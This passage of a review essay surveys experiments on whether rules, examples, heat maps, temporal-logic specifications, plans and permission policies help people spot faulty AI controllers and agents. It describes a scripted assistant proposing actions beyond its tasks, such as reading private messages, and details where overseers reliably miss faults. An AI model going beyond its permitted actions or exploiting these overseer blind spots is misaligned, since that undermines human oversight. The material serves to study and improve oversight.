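If the rules did cause overreliance in this experiment, they don't seem to have done so by making the system look more accurate. Participants overestimated its accuracy whether or not they had seen explanations, guessing on average that 74.8 per cent of its advice was right.

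The researchers wrote the rules themselves and revised them with feedback from specialists, so the rules were clear and matched the system. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond to rules that misdescribe the system, like the blind-spot robot's.

### Rules compared with other explanations

In a larger comparison by Cau and Spano, 288 people accepted or rejected loan applications. One group had no AI help, and another saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy of 83 per cent. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation each: a rule from Anchors, three similar applications, the contribution of each fact, or three sets of changes that would have reversed the prediction (counterfactuals). Participants made eight practice decisions with feedback, then eight more without feedback, and the model was right about five of the final eight.

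No two groups differed significantly in accuracy, and the researchers report that the rules had no effect on how often people agreed with the model. Twelve people described the rules as useful and easy to understand, while another twelve complained that the rules were hard to understand or gave no reasoning. Participants were poor at recognising the model's mistakes. On average across the eight applications, they agreed with 77 per cent of its wrong predictions and 69 per cent of its right ones.

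The model's displayed confidence clearly affected participants, whose odds of agreeing with a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when confidence was high. A percentage printed beside a controller's rules, such as their fidelity, might likewise influence overseers more than the rules do.

In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues compared explanations that call for different kinds of reasoning. In one study, 659 people each identified one handwritten digit. In the other, 665 people each judged whether one review was good, average or bad. "Inductive" explanations showed three similar cases, and "abductive" ones highlighted parts of the image or text. None of the explanations had an if-then form. The closest to rules were the "deductive" ones, which were computer-generated sentences about the digit or lists of the words that counted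 for and against each verdict on the review.

The similar cases were the most persuasive, even when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest this is because all three cases came from the class the model had predicted. A doubtful 4 looks more like a 4 beside three other 4s. The equivalent for a controller would be three recordings of a robot stopping in front of pallets, which might reassure an overseer more than any rule about braking.

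Silva and colleagues compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. Their 286 participants answered common-sense questions, such as which sport a person was training for, and a virtual agent suggested answers. The agent was wrong on five of the 14 questions in the main part. One group saw a decision tree with three true-or-false checks that led to the suggested answer. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, including explanations that supported the wrong suggestions.

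| Study | Closest format to rules | Compared with no explanation | Compared with other formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | If-then rules | People followed more advice (p = .049) | No significant difference from examples |
| Cau and Spano | If-then rules from Anchors | No effect on agreement reported | No effect on agreement reported |
| Cau and colleagues, digits | Generated sentences | No significant difference in agreement | Less agreement than with examples when the model was confident; mixed results against highlighting |
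| Cau and colleagues, reviews | Weighted word lists | More agreement, but only when the model was uncertain | No significant difference in agreement |
| Silva and colleagues | Decision trees | No significant difference in following | No significant difference in following |

One result from Silva and colleagues suggests that decision trees can make wrong answers seem more reasonable. Participants rated how much they agreed with each suggestion. For wrong suggestions, the average rating was 10.8 with decision trees, on the side of agreement, and about −13.6 with either scores for each feature or a sentence about the most relevant one. Both differences were statistically significant. But the tree group did not follow wrong suggestions significantly more often, and the researchers caution that a single rating question is weak evidence.

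### More persuasive than what?

Rules may be more persuasive than no explanation, but the only direct evidence is one fragile comparison in the insulin experiment. No experiment in the table found that, overall, rules led people to follow advice more than the other formats did. Where examples and rules differed, examples usually had the stronger effect. Cau and Spano also cite a stock-market experiment in which people over-relied on a confident but wrong AI more often when it gave examples than when it gave rules.

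An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (2020), suggests the opposite. According to Cau and colleagues, people made decisions about nutrition with an AI that gave either examples or the general rules behind its recommendations. Participants reported more trust in the AI when it gave rules. When its recommendation was wrong, they reached the correct answer significantly less often with rules than with examples. One would expect this pattern if rules made faulty advice more convincing.

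The lack of differences elsewhere doesn't show that all formats are equally persuasive, because most of the groups were small. An experiment with *n* people in each of two groups has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. That difference is about 1.0 for the insulin experiment (15 people per group), 0.66 for Silva and colleagues' study (roughly 36) and 0.57 for Cau and Spano's (48). All three could easily have missed a difference of 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call medium-sized.

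The experiments also compared explanation formats but did not compare plausible explanations with implausible ones. An odd rule about echo strength and a natural one about distance both count as rules, so averaging over them would hide any persuasive effect of plausibility.

Rules could still be more reassuring than examples when someone has to approve a whole controller. Anyone watching three recordings of a robot stopping for pallets can see that they leave out most of what the robot will encounter. The rule "If an obstacle is within 2 metres, brake" appears to cover every obstacle, including the grey pallets that nobody tested.

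## Experiments in which people approve or reject a controller from its rules

Two experiments from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory most closely resemble the overseer's task. Participants read the rules that limited what a simulated robot could do and decided whether a robot that obeyed them would always win a game. They had to consider all the rules together and every run those rules allowed, and the experimenters knew the right answer each time.

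### Rules with time windows

The rules were in signal temporal logic. A formula in this notation makes a claim about something that changes during a run, such as the robot's distance from a person, and says when the claim has to hold. "Always" has the symbol G (for "globally") and means that the claim holds at every moment in a time window. "Eventually" has the symbol F (for "finally") and means that it holds at least once in the window. For example:

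G[0,60](distance to the nearest person > 0.5)

In words, the robot stays more than half a metre from the nearest person from second 0 to second 60. With F in place of G, the robot would have to be that far away at least once during the minute.

Constraints like these usually leave a robot many possible runs. Take a grid five squares wide and three high. The robot starts in the bottom left corner and wins if it reaches the bottom right corner within eight steps, moving one square up, down, left or right at a time. A red player stands still in the middle of the bottom row. The robot loses if it enters the red player's square or any square that touches it, even at a corner. Suppose the rules are:

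F[0,8](at the goal) and G[0,8](distance to the red player ≥ 1)

A touching square counts as distance 1. The robot can obey these rules by going along the top row, which takes exactly eight steps and wins, or along the middle row, which takes six steps, passes right beside the red player and loses. The required distance is slightly too small, as with the fast robot's 2 metres. The rules still sound sensible because they require the robot to get there in time and keep off the red player's square. An overseer who finds the top-row route and stops looking will approve them.

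Small changes to the numbers change the right answer:

| Deadline | Minimum distance | Runs that obey the rules | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 2 squares | Only the winning route along the top row | Valid |
| 8 steps | 1 square | Some win and some lose | Invalid, because the rules allow a loss |
| 7 steps | 2 squares | None | Invalid, because no plan can obey the rules |

### Capture the flag

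In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, 62 people chose between these three answers for games of capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home (liveness) without running into any of the stationary red players (safety). Each case had a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases picked at random from a pool of 60. Participants earned a fixed $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer earned another $25.

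Each case showed the rules as a raw formula, an English translation with each condition on its own line, or a decision tree. Every participant saw a mixture of formats.

Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33 per cent. But half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would score about 50 per cent on average.

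Accuracy differed greatly between sound and faulty specifications, which the average does not show. People were right significantly more often than wrong when the rules were valid, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed a loss. Both effects were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations).

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The complexity of the rules made no significant difference either, although all were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on more complex rules and suspect that other factors masked it.

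People familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, did somewhat better. But the correlation between familiarity and score was only 0.28, and some people who knew the field well scored poorly. The 13 people who knew it well were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, though a small difference could have gone unnoticed in so small a group. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. An organisation would learn very little by asking reviewers in either group how sure they are.

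### A leaning towards yes

Siu and colleagues use the term "affirmation bias" for this leaning towards "valid". They connect it with older findings that people take longer to process negative statements and prefer to leave things as they are.

They also suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This explanation doesn't assume a bias toward approval. On the grid, someone who searches this way will correctly reject the rules that no plan can obey. However careful they are, they will approve both the valid rules and the rules that allow a loss, because both permit the top-row route.

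The remedy depends on the explanation. A warning or a stricter standard might help an overseer who tends to approve in general. But an overseer who searches for successes needs to search for failures instead, since judging the successes more strictly won't help.

The scoring probably makes the bias look worse than it was, because participants who rejected a specification also had to give the right reason. Suppose someone rejects 60 per cent of the specifications that allow a loss, but in half of those rejections says that no plan can obey the specification. That person would be scored wrong on 70 per cent of these cases but would have wrongly approved only 40 per cent, since a rejection for the wrong reason still keeps the robot out of use. Participants could not lose marks this way on valid specifications, because there was only one way to approve.

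To see whether the pattern occurred elsewhere, Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from a study of linear temporal logic, a related notation for sequences of states instead of measured quantities. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) had shown people a formula and one short run, such as a sequence of red, green and blue lights, and asked whether the run satisfied the formula. One round of questions went to students in a logic course, another to 29 researchers who already knew the notation, and a third to 11 students who thought aloud as they answered.

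These people did much better than the capture-the-flag participants. They were right significantly more often than wrong, except in the think-aloud group's answers about runs that did not satisfy the formula. The larger group of students also seemed to find such runs harder. Siu and colleagues see a parallel with their own results, and the direction is the same, but a non-significant result among 11 people is weak evidence.

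Misunderstanding the word "until" could also account for some of it. In this notation, "brake until the path is clear" requires the path to become clear at some point. Many people think it allows the robot to brake forever, so they accept a run in which the path never clears. This was the most common mistake that Greenman and colleagues identified in the yes-or-no questions, accounting for 40 of the 82 errors they classified. People who make it will tend to say yes when the answer is no, even if they have no general tendency to say yes.

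The yes-or-no questions were also easier because participants checked one run already in front of them. In capture the flag, they had to imagine the runs themselves, and they were least likely to imagine the run that mattered.

### Making people show their work

In the second experiment, Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, tried a remedy based on active learning, in which students do exercises instead of just listening. Teachers often find that students learn more this way. The team reasoned that people might judge a set of rules better if they had to build example runs before approving or rejecting the controller.

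This experiment used a simpler game, in which a blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. The red players stood still. The rules were longer than before, at 43 to 97 symbols, but used only "always" and "eventually". Each of the 55 participants judged ten sets of rules as valid or invalid and earned $15 plus $2 per correct answer. Four of them explained their reasoning aloud, and the researchers analysed these four participants' results separately.

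One group only had to judge the rules. The other two also had to steer the robot around the map to support their answer. To call a set of rules valid, they had to produce three runs that obeyed the rules and won. To call it invalid, they needed only one run that obeyed the rules and lost. For one of these two groups, software checked each run against the rules and rejected any that broke them.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
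|---|---|---|
| No runs required | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Runs required | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Runs required and checked by software | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 ± 15 per cent. All three groups did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.453). Building runs roughly doubled the time people spent and raised their accuracy by at most four or five percentage points.

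The remedy may still have a small effect. After the researchers excluded eight people who had given up, each group had 13 to 15 people. Comparing groups that small has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 16 points, but could easily miss one of five points. Hurley and colleagues also point out that active learning usually shows its benefits over a semester, whereas their participants had a single session.

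Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, identifying them mainly by how little time they spent, such as less than a minute per question in the group that built no runs. Excluding them makes sense in a test of whether the method can work. But a company applying the figures can't exclude the approvals of its own hurried reviewers, who may well do worse than 65 per cent.

Even 65 per cent accuracy isn't much use for approving controllers. If an overseer is equally accurate on sound and faulty controllers, and 5 in every 100 are faulty, the overseer approves on average about 62 of the 95 sound ones and 1.75 of the 5 faulty ones. This reduces the share of faulty controllers in use from 5 per cent to just under 3 per cent, but the overseer also rejects about a third of the sound ones.

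### Good examples and wrong verdicts

The runs people built are more informative than their scores. In the group without software checks, 34 per cent of the runs broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. Some were a step too long, and in others people had ignored part of the rules.

When the rules were valid, people who gave the right verdict were more likely than those who gave the wrong one to have built runs that obeyed the rules. When the rules were invalid, people who gave the wrong verdict were more likely to have built such runs (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸).

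This makes sense given what participants had to build. Those who wrongly approved a set of rules had to submit winning runs that obeyed the rules. They could do this without any mistake, but their runs didn't show whether another run could lose. Those who rightly rejected the rules had the much harder task of finding a losing run that obeyed them. Many submitted a losing run that broke the rules, so they were right to reject the rules but hadn't found the fault.

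On the grid, the first person draws the route along the top row. The second draws a route straight into the red player, which the rules forbid, and concludes that the rules are unsafe. Only the middle-row route justifies rejecting the controller.

Misreading seems to be only part of the difficulty. Translating the formulas into English didn't help in the first experiment, and in the second, people who could apply the rules correctly still approved bad ones. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also reports that participants with no training in logic generally did well at matching temporal-logic queries about a simulated car with descriptions of its behaviour. They mostly erred by confusing which car was in front or ignoring the extra constraints on a query. Most people could read the notation when they only had to match it to a description, though ignoring a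 constraint would be a serious mistake for an overseer.

The hard part is finding a run that obeys every rule and still ends badly. Describing a case well or producing three good examples does not replace finding such a run. A developer who shows an overseer three successful runs of a robot is offering the same evidence that misled these participants.

### Why the leaning may have disappeared

In the second experiment, people were not significantly more accurate on valid rules than on invalid ones. Either the affirmation bias had disappeared, or the experiment failed to detect it.

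The change in the answer options is probably important. With only one way to reject, participants could not lose credit for giving the wrong reason, which removed one source of extra errors on invalid rules. Guesses were also more likely to be correct, which may account for much of the rise in accuracy from 45 to 65 per cent. Participants in the two experiments did about equally well relative to chance, scoring 12 and 15 points above it.

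The groups that built runs also had a practical reason not to approve, because answering "valid" took three runs and rejecting took one. If people weigh the effort of checking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments suggest, the extra work could have offset a tendency to approve. This can't explain the results of the group that built no runs, but that group was too small to be strong evidence by itself.

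Some participants had also worked out how to look for failures. One imagined that the robot was trying to get tagged. If the rules made that impossible, the participant checked whether the robot could fail to reach the goal in time. This is a good method, and an approval process could teach it in one sentence. The tutorial may have encouraged it by illustrating the different ways to lose.

The second experiment's main analysis included only about 430 judgements, compared with 1,860 in the first experiment, where 62 people each judged 30 cases. The people the researchers excluded for rushing may also have been the most likely to say yes by default.

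Overseers may still lean towards approval. The first experiment found a large effect but used a scoring method that exaggerated it, and the second found no significant effect but used a weaker test. A designer of an approval process should expect overseers to lean somewhat towards approval, but shouldn't use the first experiment to estimate how much.

### Looking for the worst run

If people are bad at finding the losing run, software could find it for them. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing overseers a varied set of runs that barely obey the rules, because these are the most likely to defeat the rules' purpose.

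Signal temporal logic makes such runs easy to identify. *Video2STL* (2026) describes giving each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the score is the margin. For the rule that the robot must always stay at least 1 square from the red player, the margin is the robot's smallest distance from the player minus 1. The top-row route never comes closer than 2 squares, so its margin is 1. The middle-row route comes within 1 square, so its margin is 0. Sorting the routes by margin, smallest first, would put the middle-row route, which loses, at the top.

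The tool in *SPECOLA* (2026) uses these scores to help researchers choose which simulated runs to watch, since they typically generate hundreds, too many to watch in full. It compares the specification with what the robot does in simulation, so it could also expose rules that misdescribe a controller. The simulator tracks the position of every pallet, so if the blind-spot robot failed to brake for a grey one, the score for its braking rule would be negative, provided that the simulation included grey pallets and made them as hard to see as real ones.

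Small margins help only when the bad outcome lies close to a limit in the rules. If the rules on the grid didn't mention the red player, a route straight through it could score as well as any other, and an overseer would still have to notice the omission. Siu and colleagues recommend testing a similar aid that shows people example runs beside the rules. They also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't approve everything.

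### Is this model ready to sell?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested approval more directly, although they studied image classifiers instead of controllers and used explanations that were not rules. Fifty-four people played quality assurance testers at a company that sells models for recognising animals. They saw pictures of dogs, the breed the model had predicted, and a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the prediction. They then rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). More than 80 per cent of the participants reported some experience with machine learning.

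One model was sound, and others had obvious faults, such as random labels in their training data. Participants rejected the faulty models mostly because those models named visibly wrong breeds, not because of the heat maps.

Another model had a fault more like the blind-spot robot's. In its training pictures, each of ten dog breeds always appeared against its own background, such as beagles in canyons and pugs on highways, so the model could learn to recognise the background instead of the dog. It would then do well on similar pictures but fail on a beagle photographed indoors. Most participants noticed that the heat maps did not highlight what they expected, but they rejected this model less firmly than the other models, and some recommended it.

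Their verdicts depended on how the software calculated the heat map:

| Type of heat map | Average rating, sound model | Average rating, background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People clearly preferred the sound model when shown the first two types of heat map, but rated the defective model slightly higher when shown Integrated Gradients. Whether an explanation helps people tell a sound model from a defective one can therefore depend on a technical choice that they are unlikely to know about. The study reports no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether any of the three types was better than having no heat map.

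The follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), had such a group. The researchers asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5, as before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. Some saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw heat maps, scores for how much the model depended on particular concepts, or the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The researchers warned only some participants that the model might depend on an irrelevant signal. The table gives the median ratings.

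| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective for people who received no warning, because a median of 3 is not a rejection. Even after a warning, only people with concept scores rejected the defective model. Their conclusion is fair on the question of whether explanations are enough to catch the fault.

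The same table gives no sign that explanations made these people more willing to approve a defective model, though medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the defective model a median rating of 4, and those who saw an explanation gave it a 3, whichever explanation they saw. Heat maps and concept scores lowered the rating of the defective model but not that of the sound one, so they seem to have helped people distinguish the two. The training pictures lowered both ratings, which suggests general caution.

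One reason may be that a heat map can look wrong. If it highlights the canyon instead of the beagle, the viewer has a clue that something is wrong, even without knowing what the highlighting means. Concept scores give such a clue only if someone included the relevant concept. A rule about obstacles within 2 metres gives no clue that the robot ignores grey ones.

Rules can apparently have the opposite effect. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 41 law students, in four groups, whether they would trust a model for bail decisions enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model itself, 9.1 per cent said yes, compared with 88 per cent of those who saw one rule explanation of it.

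### No comparison without rules

Neither logic experiment had a group that judged the robots without seeing rules, so neither can show that the rules caused the missed faults. People who saw no rules might have done better or worse than 65 per cent.

On the grid, whether people judge the robot better by watching it or by reading its rules would depend on how it chooses among the runs those rules allow. If it takes the shortest route, it will go along the middle row and lose every time. Someone who watched a single run would reject it, while someone who read the rules and thought of the top-row route would approve it. If the robot takes the middle row only once in a hundred runs, a person who watched ten of them would probably approve it, and a careful reader of the rules would be more likely to notice the fault.

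The rules in both experiments were also faithful by design, because they determined which runs the robot could make. Every fault was therefore like the fast robot's, in that the robot followed its stated rules but doing so had bad consequences. Participants had no reason to wonder whether the robot obeyed its rules, which is the only question that matters for the blind-spot robot.

Neither team varied how sensible the rules sounded. A rule about keeping a certain distance from a red player on a grid is easy to follow, but hardly anyone has prior beliefs that would make it persuasive. The nearest evidence comes from earlier work by Rick Vinter, which Siu and colleagues describe. Vinter tested computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language for specifying software. When a specification referred to real-world things, they tended to reason informally about those things instead of working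 out what the specification implied. If overseers do the same, they may check a rule about pallets and braking less strictly than the same rule written in terms of *x* and *y*, because they already know what a sensible robot would do.

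## Experiments in which people judge agents from behaviour, plans or permissions

If people read rules about familiar things too loosely, overseers might do better to ignore the rules and watch what the controller does. With software agents that book travel or write code, they could also review a plan before it runs or approve actions one at a time. In experiments on each of these methods, people missed many faults, but the number depended heavily on what the researchers showed them.

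### Old and new versions side by side

After correcting a learning agent, a person has to decide whether the updated version is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this decision with an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. It gained points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step it took. Participants watched it play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The software then switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched their corrections. Each participant did this five times, and the researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

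The researchers recruited 308 people and analysed the results of 280, in four groups:

- 69 people learned only that the agent had changed, and the new version took over automatically.
- 62 watched the old and new versions play side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- 76 watched both versions on a randomly chosen board.
- 73 watched both versions on the board where their scores differed most.

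The last three groups chose which version to keep. A choice counted as correct if that version had the better average score over 18 boards.

When an update had made the agent worse, people who saw the high-contrast board kept the old version 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the board they had corrected. The two groups therefore wrongly approved the update 27.3 and 58.0 per cent of the time, respectively. The high-contrast group also did slightly better on updates that were improvements, so the display had not simply made people suspicious of updates.

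The test statistics imply that each percentage is based on roughly 70 to 80 harmful updates. The researchers counted every round as a separate observation, although one person could contribute five, so the difference, though large, is somewhat less certain than their p-value of 0.0002 suggests.

People who saw the corrected board again were better than the high-contrast group at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, the only one they saw in that round, so they were not being careless. Similarly, an engineer who retrains the blind-spot robot after it hits a pallet, and then watches it avoid the same pallet, learns little about how it will behave in the rest of the warehouse. The experiment can't show whether seeing the same board was better than seeing nothing, because the group without a demonstration had no choice to make.

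To find the high-contrast board, the software compared the two versions' scores under a known points system, so it already had the information needed to determine which was better. An overseer with such a system could skip the demonstration. Without one, software could look for situations in which the two versions act differently, but many of those differences won't matter. A comparison also can't expose a fault that both versions share. If the old and new blind-spot robots both ignore grey pallets, they will drive into them in the same way.

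### Decisive moments

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, had earlier tried to pick informative situations using the agent's own estimates. They called a state critical if

max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and *t* is a threshold. VIPER's measure of stakes is similar but subtracts the value of the worst action instead of the average. On an empty road, a small turn of the wheel hardly matters. When the car in front slams on its brakes, nearly every action but one is bad.

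In the main experiment, 60 people judged two policies for steering a simulated car on a highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 time steps. The other had trained for only 3,000 and crashed about once in 640. If crashes are independent, an observer counting them would need about 1.3 million time steps of driving from each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But the worse policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled.

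A third of the participants saw how each policy acted in ten critical states, a third saw a one-minute drive, and a third saw random states. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. In the situations that mattered, people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. People who had seen critical states also tended to trust the better policy more, but not significantly so. With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect on trust. The questions were also about taking control in particular situations, and someone willing to intervene now and then might still approve the policy.

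The researchers' first experiment had 72 participants and used a smaller problem, the game Pong. The researchers made up the sets of critical states themselves and put at most one error in each. People who saw the policy take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it much less and were less willing to deploy it (p < 0.0001). When an important situation was missing from the set, ratings did not fall significantly, which is more worrying for the blind-spot robot.

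The blind-spot robot would produce this kind of gap. Its network doesn't detect a grey pallet, so it would estimate that driving on is harmless, and the software would not list the pallet as critical. The overseer would see the robot respond sensibly to ten obstacles it can detect.

### Predicting an agent and choosing one

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to a situation that would make the agent act differently. Suppose Pacman takes a detour to a pill. If removing the ghost would make the agent go straight there, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

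Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tested counterfactual pictures with three Pacman agents. They had trained one to eat power pills, one to stay alive and one on the game's normal score, which gives the largest rewards for eating blue ghosts. Participants saw five typical moments from each agent's play and had to name the objects that mattered most to it. The 30 people without counterfactuals identified the right object for an average of 0.8 of the three agents, and the 23 people who saw counterfactuals from the researchers' new method averaged 1.65.

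Participants then chose which agent should play on their behalf, either to score more points or to survive longer. Counterfactuals did not significantly improve these choices, which were slightly worse with them. People had learned what the agents were trying to do but not which strategy worked better. An aggressive agent can score more by hunting blue ghosts, but the researchers point out that people often expect an agent that survives longer to score more.

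Many of the pictures were probably also inaccurate about the agents. When the researchers fed the new method's altered pictures back to the Pacman agents, only 46 to 59 per cent of the pictures produced the intended action. People can apparently learn something about an agent's general aims from explanations that are often wrong in detail.

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) found a similar difference between people's results when predicting an agent and when choosing one. The agents had to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five grid, sometimes with a wall in the way. One agent walked around walls to keep its costs down, and the other chopped through them to save time. The researchers compared counterfactuals from their own method, which prefers situations the agent can easily reach, with counterfactuals from Huber and colleagues' method. After exclusions, 63 people remained in the RACCER group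 and 58 in the other.

| | Reachable counterfactuals | Huber and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the agent's next action | 76.2% | 70.9% |
| Correct choice between the cheap and the fast agent | 53.2% | 58.6% |

The two groups differed significantly in their predictions (p = 0.0185) but not in their choices (p = 0.65). Guessing would get 50 per cent of the choices right, so neither group did well. There was no group without counterfactuals, so it is unclear whether either kind helped.

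All the agents in these two experiments were competent, so the results are about choosing a suitable agent, not rejecting a faulty one. Counterfactuals have a better record with faults. Huber and colleagues report that Olson and colleagues used them to help people tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that could not see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. The altered pictures for the flawed agent changed other objects but left the cannon alone, which suggested that the agent ignored it. Of the agents in all these experiments, this one is the most like the blind-spot robot. A counterfactual might expose the robot's fault too, but only if someone asked about a grey pallet. It might then show the robot braking once the pallet was painted orange, and few overseers would fail to see that the braking depended on colour.

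### Reviewing a plan before it runs

Agents built on language models can describe their plans in ordinary words, so an overseer can approve those plans in advance. The agents also need supervision after approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tests before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions such an agent might take, because developers build it to work in many contexts without step-by-step instructions.

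In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions as they happened, some could do both and some could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

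The researchers rated three of the original plans as flawed and three as perfect. The 63 people who could change nothing give the cleanest comparison, because they all judged the original plans:

| Task | Plan's rating out of 5 | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
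| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted 86 per cent of the flawed plans and 87 per cent of the perfect ones, so they showed almost no ability to tell the two apart. He and colleagues suspect that the flawed plans misled people because they were plausible, with a clear, logical structure that covered most of what each task required. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". But the researchers did not compare plausible flawed plans with implausible ones, so this explanation remains a guess.

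Some flaws also mattered more than others. The credit card plan was flawed, but the task usually succeeded, so people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome. The currency plan is a fairer test because it never worked. It put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. The tutorial had explained this limit. As with the fast robot, the description was accurate, but readers had to work out its consequences.

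By contrast, the plan for Japan had no faults, but the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which no one could have discovered by reading the plan.

Letting people edit the plans helped only a little. In the currency task, success rose from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. People also damaged plans that had been perfect, and in the alarm task the success rate fell significantly. Letting them correct the agent's actions helped more in the Japan trip task, where success rose from about 5 per cent to more than 20 per cent because they could see which itinerary the agent had chosen, although most still failed to correct the wrong choice. Participants earned only 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result, so they had little reason to study a plan closely. People spending their own money might take more care.

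### Rules that users write for an agent

Users can also write rules that limit an agent, rather than read rules that describe it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules in a preregistered experiment in August 2026. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

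Yan analysed 113 of 121 complete submissions. One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model had decided in advance which actions to let through and which to refer to the user. The last group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

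| | Approved every action | Model screened actions | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of extra actions that users approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of extra actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

More of the extra actions went ahead under the written rules. After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of them than people who had to approve each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the model-screened group was 14.5 points, but was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

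The "never" rules automatically blocked all 31 extra actions they covered, along with 11 necessary ones. But only 16 of the 140 rules were "never" and 10 were "allow". The other 114 were "ask", which left the decision until later, when users usually said yes. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133.

Both actions covered by the private-information rule were outside the assigned tasks, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without preventing any necessary work. Participants didn't know that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". They then approved 32 of the assistant's 46 requests to read bank transactions or private messages.

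It is unclear why people with rules approved so much more. Part of the gap in approvals arises because people who had chosen "never" received no requests to deny. That can't be the whole reason, because the rules group also let more extra actions through when the automatic blocks are counted. Setting a cautious-looking rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

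The groups were not perfectly randomised either, because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group towards the end. However, the difference between the rules group and the group that approved every action is even larger in the first 100 submissions alone (25.0 points). A more basic problem is that people may welcome an action outside the task. All 31 people with an "ask" rule who saw the request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, which hardly seems a serious mistake. The approval rates therefore overstate the number of bad decisions, but the comparison between groups is still useful because they all judged the same actions.

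In the model-screened group, the model referred all seven extra actions to the user, but users still approved almost half of them. A better detector would have made no difference for these actions unless it also changed how users responded to the warning.

### Checking what an agent has done

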